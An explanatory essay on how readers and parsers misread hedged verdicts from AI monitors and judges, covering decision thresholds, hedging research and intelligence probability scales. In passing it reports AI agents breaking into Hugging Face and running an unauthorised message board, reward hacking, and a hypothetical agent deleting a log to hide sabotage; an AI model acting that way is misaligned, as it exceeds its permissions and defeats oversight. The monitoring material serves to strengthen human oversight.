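# How hedged verdicts from AI monitors and judges get misread

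## From an AI judge's verdict to a decision

Language models now do much of the checking of other AI systems. A *judge* is a language model that assesses another system's output, for example by marking an answer correct or incorrect. A *monitor* is a model that reviews an AI system's actions or text for signs of misconduct. Most of the systems they check are agents, which are models that carry out long tasks using tools, for example to run commands and edit files. Judges and monitors both produce a *verdict*, which is the conclusion about a single item, and usually a *rationale*, which is a free-text explanation of the verdict.

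Verdicts are often hedged. A *hedge* is a word or phrase that weakens commitment to a claim, such as "possibly" or "appears to". A *probability word*, such as "likely", expresses how probable the claim is; intelligence writers call these "words of estimative probability". A person or program then has to use the hedged verdict to decide whether to stop the agent, look closer or do nothing, and can misread a sound verdict at this step.

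AI companies, outside organisations and governments already run monitors during training, evaluation and deployment, according to *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) by METR, a research group that tests what AI systems can do. They use monitors because there is too much material for people to read themselves. One investigation by the AI company Anthropic covered 481 million transcripts, the step-by-step records of what agents did and wrote. *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), by Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, compares reading them all to reading *War and Peace* more than a million times, even if each transcript were short. METR had the same problem when it investigated an incident of July 2026, in which hundreds of OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents left about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2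 million file fragments from a message board they had set up without permission. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes how the METR team used AI models to do the reading, spent roughly $400,000 on it, and finished with doubts about whether those models had reported the truth. Even if every report were true, it would still be uncertain whether the people reading the reports had understood them correctly.

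### One verdict, four steps

For example, a coding agent finishes a maintenance job on a company's servers, and a log file that recorded some of its commands is now missing. A monitor reviews the session and writes, "no clear evidence of sabotage; the deleted log could be intentional, but this is likely benign".

The monitor first makes an assessment. Suppose that, if asked for a number, it would put the chance of sabotage at 10%. It then puts the assessment into words, which loses the number, because a dozen different sentences could express 10% and this one could express several other numbers. Next, a person or a *parser* reads the sentence. A parser is software that turns a judge's text into a label or number. Recovering a label from text, whether by fixed rules or with a second model, is called *verdict extraction*. The last step is the action, where someone either opens the backup of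 the log or does not.

A *misreading* happens at the third step, when a reader or parser takes a verdict to mean something other than what the judge's text expressed, whether or not the verdict was right. If the agent deleted the log to hide its tracks, "likely benign" favored the wrong explanation, but a reader who took the note to mean a 10% chance of sabotage still read it correctly. If the agent deleted the log to free disk space, a reader who took the note for an accusation misread it, and the company wasted an hour. A wrong verdict and a misreading can also cancel out. For example, a monitor underrates real sabotage, but the company catches the culprit because a careless reader takes the mild note for an alarm. A study that compares only final decisions with the truth will count that as a success.

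Misreading a verdict is a different problem from the monitor getting it wrong, and the two need different fixes. Readers can still misunderstand a better monitor's sentences, and a cleaner format won't help if the monitor overlooked the evidence. Misreadings are also hard to measure, because a researcher needs a record of what the text expressed, separate from what happened, and a loosely worded sentence may not express a single number.

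Short notes are misread partly because they mix up quantities that a decision needs to keep apart. *Likelihood* is how probable the judge considers the claim. *Confidence* is how good the basis for that assessment is. *Severity* is how much harm would follow if the suspected conduct were real. In the example, "likely benign" is about likelihood. "No clear evidence" sounds as if it were too, but it fits confidence better, and it is weaker than it looks because the missing log is itself evidence. A monitor that had read a complete log and found nothing could use the same three words on far better grounds. The note doesn't indicate severity, since "the deleted log" could be a scratch file on a test machine or the audit trail of a payment system.

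### OpenAI's monitoring layers

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (29 October 2026) describes a chain of this kind that the company uses to monitor its internal agents. Layer 0 consists of activation probes, layer 1 is a model-based reviewer, layer 2 is an investigative agent and layer 3 is an automated investigation. Human responders come next, and the stated aim is for them to step in before an incident escalates.

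An activation probe is a small classifier that reads the numbers inside a model as it runs, instead of the text it puts out. To find a signal to probe for, Goodfire's researchers compared average internal numbers across simple synthetic code examples. They found one that accompanies reward hacking, which is cheating that satisfies a test or training objective without doing the task. They also found that probes caught cases that monitors reading the models' written reasoning had missed. A probe outputs a score, which has no wording to misread, but someone still has to choose the cut-off above which it counts as a detection.

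Assessments are first put into words at layer 1, where a language model does the reviewing. The chain then needs a short answer at every hand-over, because a case either goes up to the next layer or stops, and the alert that finally reaches a responder will be shorter than the assessment behind it. IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) describes an earlier OpenAI monitor, built on GPT-5.4 Thinking, that reviewed tool use and internal reasoning in sessions after they ended. It gave suspicious sessions a category and a severity level and sent them to people for review. Both fields are useful, but neither is a likelihood. A reviewer who opens a case marked "high severity" may well think the problem is probably real, when the label only describes how bad it would be if it were real.

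Flagged cases can also be dropped before they reach a person. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, looks at how companies test their monitors with synthetic attacks, which are transcripts that researchers construct to contain the kind of harm a misaligned agent might do. It notes that Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag these transcripts but not how many reach human review, and later filters can discard a flagged transcript. GovAI asks companies to publish the share of attacks that reach a reviewer and the share of those that the reviewer escalates. The second figure would be more useful here, because when a flagged attack reaches a reviewer and isn't escalated, the failure lies in how the reviewer read it or in what they then decided.

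In some systems, no person reads the verdict. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a feature of OpenAI's coding agent Codex in which a separate agent approves or denies any action that would leave the sandbox, the restricted area where Codex may work freely. In the paper's illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewing agent, which approved 713 and denied 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. "Approve" or "deny" is a *structured verdict*, one given in fixed fields with a limited set of allowed values, so software can act on it without interpreting prose. This format doesn't remove the uncertainty. A reviewing agent that would have written "likely fine, though the network call is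 odd" must instead decide whether "likely fine" is good enough to approve, so the agent, rather than the reader, weighs the harm a mistake could do.

### The decision threshold

How good is good enough depends on two costs. Call F the cost of a false alarm, acting when the agent did nothing wrong, and M the cost of a miss, doing nothing when the misconduct was real. If p is the probability of misconduct, acting costs (1 − p) × F on average and doing nothing costs p × M. Acting is the cheaper course when (1 − p) × F is less than p × M, which rearranges to

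p > t, where t = F / (F + M).

Other fields use the same rule. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) derives it for security operations centres, the teams that watch a company's network for intrusions, to replace the usual 50% cutoff. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) applies it to an AI system that can keep a donated kidney in the standard order of offers or route it outside that order. The paper assigns a penalty of 1 to a false positive and β to a false negative, so the threshold is 1/(1 + β). The main results use a β of 0.5, which puts the threshold at two thirds, so a 60% chance is not enough.

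Monitoring for sabotage usually has a low threshold. Suppose a needless check counts as a loss of 1 and a missed sabotage as a loss of 99. Then t is 1/100, or 1%. At the running example's probability of 10%, the average loss is 0.9 from checking and 9.9 from ignoring the note. Even a verdict of "misconduct unlikely" calls for a check, because few people who write "unlikely" mean a probability below 1%.

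A ratio of 99 to 1, which may look rigged, is close to the one in an example in *From Correlation to Cause* (2026), where a monitor flags faulty drafts before they go to customers. An error that gets through costs $50 and a needless review costs 42 cents, a ratio of about 119 to 1, so the rule gives a threshold of roughly 0.8%. The example assumes that 2% of drafts contain an error, which puts an average draft above the threshold before the monitor checks it. Skipping the review therefore makes sense only if the monitor's verdict lowers the probability of an error from 2% to below roughly 0.8%.

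The rule requires a probability, but many monitors output something else. In *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026), a language model reviews an agent that a teammate may be luring into breaking its operator's rules. One version returns a suspicion score from 0 to 10, and another returns a probability from 0 to 100. A suspicion score of 1 out of 10 can't be read as a 10% chance until someone has counted how often cases with that score turn out to be real. In *From Correlation to Cause*, for example, the best cut-off is high, at 15 on the scale of the internal signal the monitor reads, even though the break-even probability is under 1%. A strong signal there rarely appears when there is no real error.

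A misreading does damage when it changes the decision, which happens only if the probability p that the text expresses and the probability q that the reader understands fall on opposite sides of the threshold t. If t is 1%, a reader who reads a 10% verdict as 2% is wrong by a factor of five but still orders the check, while a reader who reads it as 0.5% closes the case. At the kidney study's threshold of two thirds, neither misreading would change the decision, but reading 60% as 70% would.

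Slips in a constant direction do more harm than scattered ones of the same size might suggest. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) studies agents that must either act on their own prediction or hand the case to a person, and it proves that a systematic bias in the agent's probability shifts the effective threshold by the same amount, with expected cost rising as the bias grows. The arithmetic carries over to readers. Someone who takes every verdict to be five percentage points less suspicious than its wording is, in effect, working with a threshold of 6% where 1% was right, and will pass over everything in between. (The cost model differs slightly. In *Act or Escalate?* a check costs the same whether or not it finds anything, so the threshold is F/M. With costs of 1 and 99 that makes 1.01% instead of 1%; with costs of 1 and 2 it makes 50% instead of 33%.)

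F and M can also change. F depends on what a flag triggers, and *Pre-Crime for Agents* points out that a flag that halts the agent needs a different threshold from one that triggers a review. If F is 1 for a check and 20 for halting the maintenance job, the threshold for halting is 20/119, about 17%, so a 10% verdict justifies the check but not the halt. F also grows with use. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a guard that scores each action from 0 to 100 and either allows it or sends it to a person, whose reliability falls as cases pile up. Each needless escalation is only an annoyance in itself, but it makes the next real one easier to miss, so the best threshold depends on the reviewer's load. This is a serious objection to checking everything above 1%, and a company with few reviewers may be right to set the threshold higher.

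The rule accounts for severity through M and likelihood through p, but it has no symbol for confidence, which is perhaps why confidence is so often left out. The framework for security alerts treats confidence separately. When uncertainty about an alert is high, the team escalates it even if the probability falls slightly short of the threshold. The deleted log would qualify, since nobody can be sure about a session when part of its record is missing.

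### Different readings of the same note

At a threshold of 1% and an assessment of 10%, the company should check the log. Suppose a script first searches the monitor's note for the word "sabotage". It finds the word and raises an alert. The alert is right only by accident, because "no sabotage of any kind" would also have triggered it. A script that searches for "benign" would find that word in the same sentence and wrongly close the case.

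A second language model, used to extract the verdict, would parse the grammar correctly, but its answer depends on the question. It can reasonably answer "no" both when asked whether the monitor reports sabotage and when asked whether the monitor rules sabotage out. The check is skipped if the software files the first "no" as "clear", but goes ahead if it files the second as "unresolved". The extracting model has interpreted the note correctly both times, so any mistake was made by whoever decided to treat the lack of a sabotage report as ruling sabotage out.

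Suppose two people read the note. The first reads to the end, takes "likely benign" as the conclusion and "no clear evidence" as support for it, puts the chance of sabotage at perhaps one in 500, and moves on. The second stops at "could be intentional", assumes that an agent that deletes a log on purpose has something to hide, and puts the chance at one in five. The second reader is reading too much into the note, because agents also delete files on purpose to tidy up, and the note leaves the reason open. But that error does no harm at this threshold, since one in five and one in ten both call for the check. The first reader's error is more harmful because it means skipping a check that was needed.

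Another reader correctly takes the note to mean 10%, finds that reassuringly low, and closes the case. The mistake is in this reader's threshold for closing a case, and a better-worded note would not fix it.

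## What linguists and psychologists have found that hedges convey

A hedge conveys more than the probability that the readers of the log note disagreed about. Its wording also affects which outcome readers think about, how well founded they take the claim to be and what they feel advised to do. Most of the evidence comes from experiments about stocks, medical treatments, criminal trials and climate forecasts. None of them used verdicts from an AI, so applying their results to what a monitor writes is an inference.

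### Hedging the content or the commitment

The linguist George Lakoff introduced the term "hedge" in *Hedges* (1973) for words "whose job is to make things fuzzier or less fuzzy". To describe categories without a sharp boundary, such as tallness, he used fuzzy set theory, a branch of mathematics in which a thing belongs to a set to some degree between 0 and 1. A man of 5'7" might be tall to degree 0.3 and a man of 5'11" to degree 0.8. A hedge changes these degrees. "Sort of tall" raises them for men of medium height and lowers them sharply for the tallest, because a man who is really tall isn't sort of tall.

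Some of Lakoff's hedges also imply something they don't state. "Technically" asserts that something meets the definition of a category and implies that it lacks something else that matters. His example was Richard Nixon, who was technically a Quaker but did not hold the religious and ethical views that people associate with Quakers. If a monitor writes that an agent "technically had permission to delete the log", it confirms the permission but hints that the deletion was improper. A parser that checks for permission would record the permission and miss the hint.

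Words like "sorta" and "partly" change what a sentence claims. In *Hedging in discourse*, the philosopher Peter van Elswyk separates them from hedges that change how firmly the speaker stands behind the claim. "The monstera sorta wilted" describes a plant in middling condition, while "The monstera wilted, I think" describes a wilted plant but shows that the speaker isn't sure. The two kinds of hedge are easy to confuse in a monitor's note. "The agent partly disabled logging" may be a confident report of a partial act, and a reader who takes "partly" for doubt will discount it.

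Van Elswyk argues that a plain statement signals that the speaker knows it to be true, and that a hedge replaces that signal with a weaker one. His test is to put "I don't know, but" in front of a sentence. "I don't know, but the monstera wilted" sounds contradictory, while "I don't know, but I think the monstera wilted" sounds fine. The test also shows that the same words can hedge in one conversation and not in another. "The monstera might have wilted" is a hedged answer if someone asks which plant wilted, but an unhedged yes if they ask whether the monstera might have wilted.

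This matters for monitors because people often read their sentences without seeing the question that prompted them. Suppose someone asks a monitor whether a deletion could have been intentional, and it replies that the deletion could be intentional. That is a firm answer to a question about possibility, but it looks like a tentative accusation when it is pasted into an alert on its own.

If a plain statement already signals knowledge, adding "certainly" may not strengthen it. In a lecture on his own research, *EADM Lifetime Contribution Award, SPUDM 2025*, the psychologist Karl Halvor Teigen (2025) reports that people found "Jack has two cars" more believable than the same claim with an assurance that it was certain. He suggests that the assurance implies the claim is disputed, or makes a fact sound like an estimate. By the same logic, "this is certainly benign" may reassure a reviewer less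 than "the agent deleted the log to free disk space".

People also hedge for reasons other than doubt. The linguist Ken Hyland examined 26 molecular biology articles for *Writing without conviction?* and concluded that researchers hedge to be precise and cautious, and also to show deference to colleagues who might object. Hedging is common in speech too, and *Hedged testimony* cites a measurement of one hedge every fifteen seconds in some settings. Language models learned to write from human text, so a monitor's "may" could also be a convention, in which case a reader who takes every hedge as a sign of doubt would overestimate the monitor's uncertainty.

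### Directionality

Teigen described to a class of students a lottery with 1,000 tickets, ten prizes of $100 and one of $1,000. He asked them to complete the sentence "In this lottery, it is possible to win ...", and 80% wrote $1,000. He then asked them to complete "it is almost impossible to win ...", and they wrote $1,000 again. The odds were the same both times, but "possible" draws attention to winning and "almost impossible" to not winning.

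Hedges have a property that Teigen named *directionality*. A positive phrase, such as "a small chance", directs attention to the event happening, and a negative phrase, such as "unlikely" or "not certain", directs it to the event not happening. Directionality doesn't depend on whether the event is welcome. "A high risk of sabotage" is positive because it directs attention to sabotage happening.

Teigen first demonstrated this with two imaginary forecasters. Forecaster A said it was possible that the oil price would reach $20 in October, and B said it was not quite certain that it would. Two thirds of one group thought B had the higher probability in mind. Teigen told another group that the price did reach $20 and asked who had been more right. Two thirds of them chose A, whose wording suggested that the price would reach $20, even though B had implied a higher probability.

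Teigen and Wibecke Brun later developed a simple test for directionality, in which people complete a sentence with a reason. People complete "It is possible that she will win, because ..." with the player's strengths, and "It is uncertain that she will win, because ..." with her opponent's. Teigen's review of the field, *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* (2022), reports that almost everyone agrees on the direction of most phrases, even though people disagree widely about what probabilities they stand for. In a monitor's verdict, "there is a small chance of sabotage, because ..." leads to a reason for suspicion, such as a missing log, while "sabotage is unlikely, because ..." leads to a reason for trust, such as the agent's good record. A reviewer will probably look for different things depending on which phrase they read.

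The direction of a hedge also affects decisions. *The Directionality of Verbal Probability Expressions* (Teigen and Brun, 1999) reports an experiment in which people advised a woman on whether to try a new and controversial migraine treatment. Nearly everyone recommended it when told there was "some possibility" it would help, but only a third did when told it was "quite uncertain" whether it would help. People took both phrases to mean a probability of about 30 to 35%. In another group, given only a numerical probability, 58% recommended the treatment.

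The threshold rule can't explain this result. It assumes that two readers with the same probability estimate and the same stakes will make the same choice, but here the wording changed readers' choices without changing their probability estimates. So different wording might, after all, have helped the reader who correctly took the log note to mean 10% and closed the case. If the note had said "there is a small chance of sabotage," that reader might have checked.

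The closest evidence on warnings comes from climate research. *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, by Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, describes an earlier computer game in which players were less willing to evacuate when they read that a landslide was "unlikely" than when they read that it had "a small probability". The paper also reports eight preregistered experiments with 4,150 people. In one, 481 UK residents read either "it is unlikely" or "there is a small possibility". Readers put "unlikely" at 24% on average and "a small possibility" at 19%, so the negative phrase conveyed slightly higher odds. Yet 97% of those who read "unlikely" completed the sentence with a reason the event might not happen, compared with 20% of those who read "a small possibility".

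The negative phrase also made the forecast look less well supported. Asked about a scientist on a panel who called a temperature rise "unlikely", 48% thought the scientist disagreed with the others, compared with 22% when the scientist spoke of "a small possibility". A later experiment with 802 people compared four ways of wording a forecast about global warming reaching 3°C:

| Wording | Average estimate of how many scientists in 100 agree | Readers who focused on the warming happening |
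|---|---|---|
| "It is unlikely" that it will | 42 | 34% |
| "There is a small probability" that it will | 59 | 75% |
| "There is a 10–33% probability" that it will | 62 | 79% |
| "It is likely" that it will not | 40 | 39% |

"Unlikely" is a statement about likelihood, but the column on agreement shows that readers also took it as a sign that the forecast had a weaker basis. A monitor with excellent grounds for putting sabotage at 10% might therefore seem poorly informed if it writes "sabotage is unlikely". Writing "likely benign" instead could help. In a separate experiment with 497 people, a statement that warming was likely to stay below 2°C looked better supported than one that it was unlikely to exceed 2°C. But "likely benign" would still not draw attention to the possibility of sabotage.

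These effects have limits. Concern about warming did not differ between the four wordings in the table, although in a separate experiment with 873 people, "a small probability" caused more concern than "unlikely". The effect on perceived agreement also shrank when a forecast went beyond what readers already expected. A reviewer who considers sabotage by an AI far-fetched may think a warning has little support however the monitor words it.

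Researchers also disagree about whether directionality is separate from probability. In *Predicting the directionality of probability words from their membership functions* (2003), Budescu, Karelitz and Wallsten had people rate how well each phrase described probabilities from 0 to 1, and found that these ratings were related to the phrase's direction. The link holds across the vocabulary as a whole, since most negative phrases describe low probabilities, but it can't explain Marianne's case, where the two phrases had about the same numerical meaning. There are also exceptions at both ends of the scale, such as "a slight possibility", which is low but positive, and "not completely certain", which is high but negative.

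Teigen's review describes research in which people's choice of direction depended on the earlier probability. They usually called an event "probable" if its probability had risen from 30% to 60%, and "not certain" if it had fallen from 90% to 60%. If monitors do the same, "it is not certain that this was sabotage" could come from a monitor that still rates sabotage as more likely than not. A reader who sees only the final note could not tell that the monitor's estimate had started at 90%.

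Direction also matters when a reader gets several verdicts at once, as can happen in a system with layers of review. According to *Combining verbal forecasts*, when two advisers each call an event "rather likely", some listeners conclude that it is "quite likely". Combining negative phrases has the opposite effect, even when the phrases describe high probabilities. Two reviewing models might each put the probability of sabotage at 80% and write that it is "not completely certain", and a person who reads both notes could end up less worried than after reading one.

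### Verdicts that sound like advice

If a phrase draws attention to one outcome, readers may take it as advice to prepare for that outcome. Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, tested this in two experiments, with 258 and 601 people. Participants read a financial adviser's forecast of whether a fictional company's stock would rise substantially. The forecast was either in words ("unlikely" or "likely") or in numbers (about 20% or 70% in the first experiment, 25% or 75% in the second). They imagined acting on the forecast, learned what the stock did, and rated the adviser's accuracy, their trust in the adviser, and how much credit or blame the adviser deserved.

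In the second experiment they also rated, before learning the outcome, how clearly the forecast conveyed a probability and how clearly it conveyed a recommendation. The adviser had made no recommendation. Even so, people who read "unlikely" found the recommendation clearer than the probability, and people who read "about a 25% chance" found the probability clearer than the recommendation. With high probabilities the same pattern was much weaker, and for the word "likely" it was not statistically significant. (One sentence in the paper's results has numbers giving the clearer recommendation at low probabilities. It is apparently a slip, because the discussion gives the opposite result.)

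The implied advice then affected the adviser's reputation. When a stock described as "unlikely" to rise did rise, the adviser lost more credibility than one who had given a number, by 0.96 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.80 in the second. When the stock fell, the adviser who had said "unlikely" was seen as more credible, by 0.80 and 0.46 standard deviations. For high probabilities, using words or numbers made no difference, presumably because "likely" and "75%" both suggest buying.

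The participants' own translations of "unlikely" into numbers rule out a simpler explanation that Collins and Mandel considered, which is that people read the word as a bolder forecast than 25% and reward or punish it accordingly. On average, participants put "unlikely" at 48%, which is closer to even odds than 25% is. Juanchich and colleagues found much lower figures for the same word, 19% and 24%, and Collins and Mandel have no firm explanation for why theirs was so high. One reviewer of their paper objected that the numerical forecasts contained the word "chance", which may itself sound encouraging. Collins and Mandel disagree but did not test this.

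This suggests that reviewers take a monitor's "sabotage is unlikely" as advice to close the case, even if nobody asked the monitor for advice or told it how much harm a missed sabotage would do. They may also come to trust that advice more than they should. If a monitor writes "unlikely" whenever it puts the chance of sabotage at 10%, and its estimates are accurate, nine in ten of those cases will be harmless. Closing them will usually seem to have been right, even though all of them should have stayed open if the threshold for closing a case was a 1% chance of sabotage. These inferences go well beyond the experiments, in which each person judged one forecast about a profit they hoped to make.

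Collins and Mandel recommend giving forecasts as numbers and giving advice openly, with reasons. But numbers can also steer readers somewhat toward thinking about why an outcome would or wouldn't happen. In the research Teigen reviews, people who completed "The team has a 30% chance of success, because ..." gave reasons for success about as often as reasons against it. For unwelcome outcomes, most of the reasons people gave were for why the outcome would happen, even at lower percentages. "A 10% chance of sabotage" may therefore read as a mild warning, which is an advantage when the threshold is low.

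### Tact and severity

People also choose weak words to be polite. Linguists who study politeness have long argued that understatement protects the listener from offence and the speaker from blame. Teigen's review cites research by Bonnefon and Villejoubert (2006) on understatement in bad news. A doctor may call a tumour "possibly" malignant when it probably is, and keep "probably" for cases that are close to certain. Patients often recognise the tact and assume a higher probability, but anyone who takes the doctor literally will be too optimistic.

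A monitor's report that an agent "possibly" concealed its actions can be misread in the same way. A reader who expects the monitor to soften bad news, perhaps because the note is going to the team that built the agent, will take "possibly" to mean "probably", while one who assumes that software doesn't do this will take the word literally. Only tests of how models choose their words can show whether the monitor softens bad news, and so which reader is right.

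Harris and Corner (2011) also found that people put a higher number on the same probability phrase when the outcome was worse. Comparisons like this have to account for rarity, because disasters are rarer than nuisances and people give lower numbers for rare events. One explanation for the severity effect is again politeness, since readers who expect people to soften bad news will correct for it. Another is that underestimating a disaster usually does more damage than overestimating one, so readers may prefer to overestimate.

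Either way, severity can count twice, because the threshold already accounts for it. Suppose a monitor puts the chance of sabotage at 10% and writes that it is "unlikely" that the agent deliberately destroyed a payment system's audit trail. A reader alarmed by the loss of the audit trail might take "unlikely" to mean 20%, though they would not read it that way if the agent had deleted a scratch file. Both figures are above the 1% threshold for checking, so the misreading doesn't affect that decision. But the threshold for halting the maintenance job is about 17%, so this reader would halt the job even though the monitor's estimate was too low to justify it.

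The word "can" blurs likelihood and severity further. Teigen and his colleagues asked people to explain why activities such as mountain climbing are risky, and found that they always mentioned severity but rarely probability. Instead, people used "can", as in "you can fall and be killed". The researchers also showed people test results for a batch of computer batteries and asked how long a battery "can" last. People tended to pick extreme values that very few batteries had reached. A monitor that writes "this deletion could affect 40,000 payment records" may likewise be giving the worst case, and a reader who takes 40,000 as the expected number will overestimate the harm.

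### Weak evidence and "no clear evidence"

Weak evidence for a claim should make the claim at least slightly more probable, but readers sometimes treat it as evidence against the claim. Martire and colleagues (2013) gave people a summary of a theft trial in which a forensic expert gave weaker or stronger evidence of guilt, expressed in words or numbers. When the evidence was weak, people tended to become less convinced that the defendant was guilty. This *weak evidence effect* was most apparent when the expert used words.

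A likely reason is that readers have expectations about what an expert would find. If a prosecution witness offers only "weak support", readers infer that there was no stronger evidence and count its absence against the claim. They may draw the same inference from a monitor's note that a missing log "provides limited support for sabotage".

The effect can be large enough to reverse a decision. Suppose that 2% of sessions like this one involve sabotage, and that a missing log is three times as common in those sessions as in harmless ones. The missing log should triple the odds of sabotage from 2 to 98 to 6 to 98, or just under 6%. A reader who mistakes it for equally strong evidence against sabotage divides the odds by three instead and gets about 0.7%. If the threshold for checking a case is 1%, that reader closes a case that the starting probability of 2% was already enough to justify checking.

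This isn't always a mistake. If sabotage would almost certainly leave strong traces, and the monitor has searched everything, then finding only weak traces does make sabotage less probable. The inference fails in the running example because the agent deleted the log where strong traces would most likely have been.

"No clear evidence of sabotage" can be misread in a similar way because of its grammar. The "no" applies to the evidence, so the phrase means that the monitor did not find clear evidence. It is true if the monitor proved the deletion harmless, but also if it found weak signs of sabotage, found nothing at all or never looked. "Clear evidence of no sabotage" is true only if the monitor has good grounds for ruling sabotage out. A reader who confuses the two phrases mistakes a lack of clear evidence for a finding that there was no sabotage.

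In everyday English, people usually say "I don't think it was sabotage" to mean "I think it wasn't", although the literal meaning is only that they lack the belief that it was. Readers will interpret a note that "the monitor does not believe this was sabotage" the same way, even if the monitor had too little information to form a view.

Such phrases can also alarm people. Linguists have suggested that a denial brings to mind the claim it denies, so "no evidence of sabotage" in a report on a routine session may make a reader wonder who suspected sabotage. The word "clear" in "no clear evidence" adds to the suspicion, because a writer who had found nothing could have written "no evidence". One reader of the log note may therefore infer that there was some unclear evidence, while another may infer that the monitor has ruled sabotage out. The monitor would leave less room for either guess if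 it specified what it had examined, for example by writing that the surviving commands show no sabotage and that nobody has yet opened the backup of the deleted log.

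## Experiments on how readers of intelligence reports interpret probability words

Hedged verdicts were a problem in intelligence reports long before AI monitors existed. Analysts write about things they can't observe directly, such as another government's plans, and their readers have to act without seeing most of the evidence. Intelligence agencies have tried official scales that tie each probability word to a range of numbers, and psychologists have measured how closely readers follow those scales.

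### "Serious possibility"

In March 1951, US intelligence agencies issued an estimate concluding that an attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later, the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked Sherman Kent, a member of the board that oversaw such estimates, what odds the phrase meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The chairman was jolted, because he and his staff had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds.

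In his 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability*, Kent reports asking the rest of the board what odds they had in mind. All of them had agreed to the wording, yet the lowest answer was about 20 to 80 and the highest was 80 to 20. It is therefore hard to say that the policy staff misread the estimate, because their low figure may have matched what one board member meant, and the board had never agreed on a number for readers to recover.

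Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, tried to standardize the vocabulary. They first attached odds to 11 phrases but gave up, because the evidence behind most estimates couldn't support such fine distinctions and readers wouldn't have noticed them. On their second attempt, they started from the numbers and used five ranges: "almost certain" (93 ± 6%), "probable" (75 ± 12%), "chances about even" (50 ± 10%), "probably not" (30 ± 10%) and "almost certainly not" (7 ± 5%). They reserved "possible" for things nobody could put odds on and banned adjectives in front of it, which ruled out "serious possibility".

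Kent also worried about hedges that pile up. He thought readers should take "likely" as the only statement of odds in "we believe it likely", because writers add "we believe" out of modesty. If a reader took each hedge to mean 75% and multiplied them, the result would be about 56%, which is lower than the writer meant. A parser that subtracted something for every hedge would likewise misread a monitor's verdict that "it appears likely that the agent deleted the log on purpose". Another reason Kent disliked "appears" and "seems" is that writers who use them seldom explain what gave them the impression or how much weight it deserves.

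In *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, published in the same issue of the CIA's journal, Wark asked 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers to choose a percentage for each of 41 expressions. He counted an expression as having an agreed meaning if at least 70% of the answers fell within ten points of the most common one. "Likely" met this standard, with 83% of analysts close to 70%, and so did "unlikely", with 80% close to 20%. "Serious possibility" did not, because the analysts' answers had two peaks and only 49% were close to the most common answer, 60%. "Could", "might", "possibly", "suggests" and "apparently" also didn't meet the standard.

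Policy officers generally gave lower numbers than analysts did, as the Policy Planning Staff had in 1951. (For "serious possibility" itself, though, their most common answer was 70%, higher than the analysts'.)

By this standard, "likely" has a fairly stable meaning in the note about the deleted log, but "could be intentional" does not. Even "likely" doesn't help much, because if "likely benign" means a 70% chance that the deletion was harmless, it implies a 30% chance of sabotage, three times the monitor's estimate.

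### The scale in ICD 203

Kent never got his table printed in the national estimates, but US intelligence agencies now have a scale much like it. It appears in ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive better known as ICD 203. (ODNI is the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies.) Analysts who express a likelihood in words have to use one of two sets of terms:

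| Term | Equivalent term | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

The directive treats confidence separately from likelihood and bases it on the evidence and logic behind a judgement. Analysts may call their confidence high or low, but they must not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. They must also explain what makes them uncertain and, where appropriate, what new information would change their minds.

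On this scale a 10% chance of sabotage is "very unlikely", so the monitor should have called the deletion "very likely benign". "Likely benign" would mean a 55 to 80% chance that it was harmless, which leaves a 20 to 45% chance of sabotage. A reviewer who applied ICD 203 carefully would halt the maintenance job, because even 20% is above the halting threshold of about 17%. The scale makes the misreading worse here because only the reviewer is following it.

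### Where readers see the numbers

Readers usually don't know the scale the writer uses for probability words. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, tested ways of communicating it to them. They recruited 924 members of the public, just over half of them in Australia, and showed each person eight sentences from US intelligence reports, such as a forecast that the situation in Afghanistan would "very likely" continue to deteriorate. "Very unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" and "very likely" each appeared in two of the sentences. For each sentence, participants gave their lowest, highest and best estimates of the probability the report's authors had in mind.

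One group saw only the probability words. A second could click a link to open the ICD 203 table, and a third could hover over a word to see its range. A fourth saw the range in brackets after the word, as in "very unlikely (05–20%)".

The main measure was the overlap between a reader's range and the official range, divided by the total span of the two ranges. For example, if a reader takes "very unlikely" to mean 1 to 15% and the official range is 5 to 20%, the ranges share 10 percentage points out of a total span of 19, for a score of 53%.

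| What readers saw | Average overlap with the official range | Best estimates inside the official range |
|---|---|---|
| Word only | 32% | 59% |
| Word, with a link to the table | 39% | 64% |
| Word, with the range on mouse-over | 40% | 65% |
| Word, with the range in brackets | 66% | 82% |

The link did little mainly because people didn't use it. Only 47% of those who had it opened the table, and they did so for an average of two sentences out of eight. About as many people used the mouse-over, but they used it more often. Few readers look up a word like "likely", because they already have a meaning for it and can't see from the sentence that the writer's is different.

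Failure to open the table explains only part of the misreading. When Wintle and colleagues counted only the people who had opened it at least once, the overlap rose only from 39% to 44%. These readers had opened the table for only some of the sentences, and they had to remember the official range and use it in place of a meaning they had used all their lives. Even weather forecasters trained to link particular phrases with particular numbers still vary as much as other people when the context changes. When the range is given in brackets, readers don't have to remember it and can't easily miss it.

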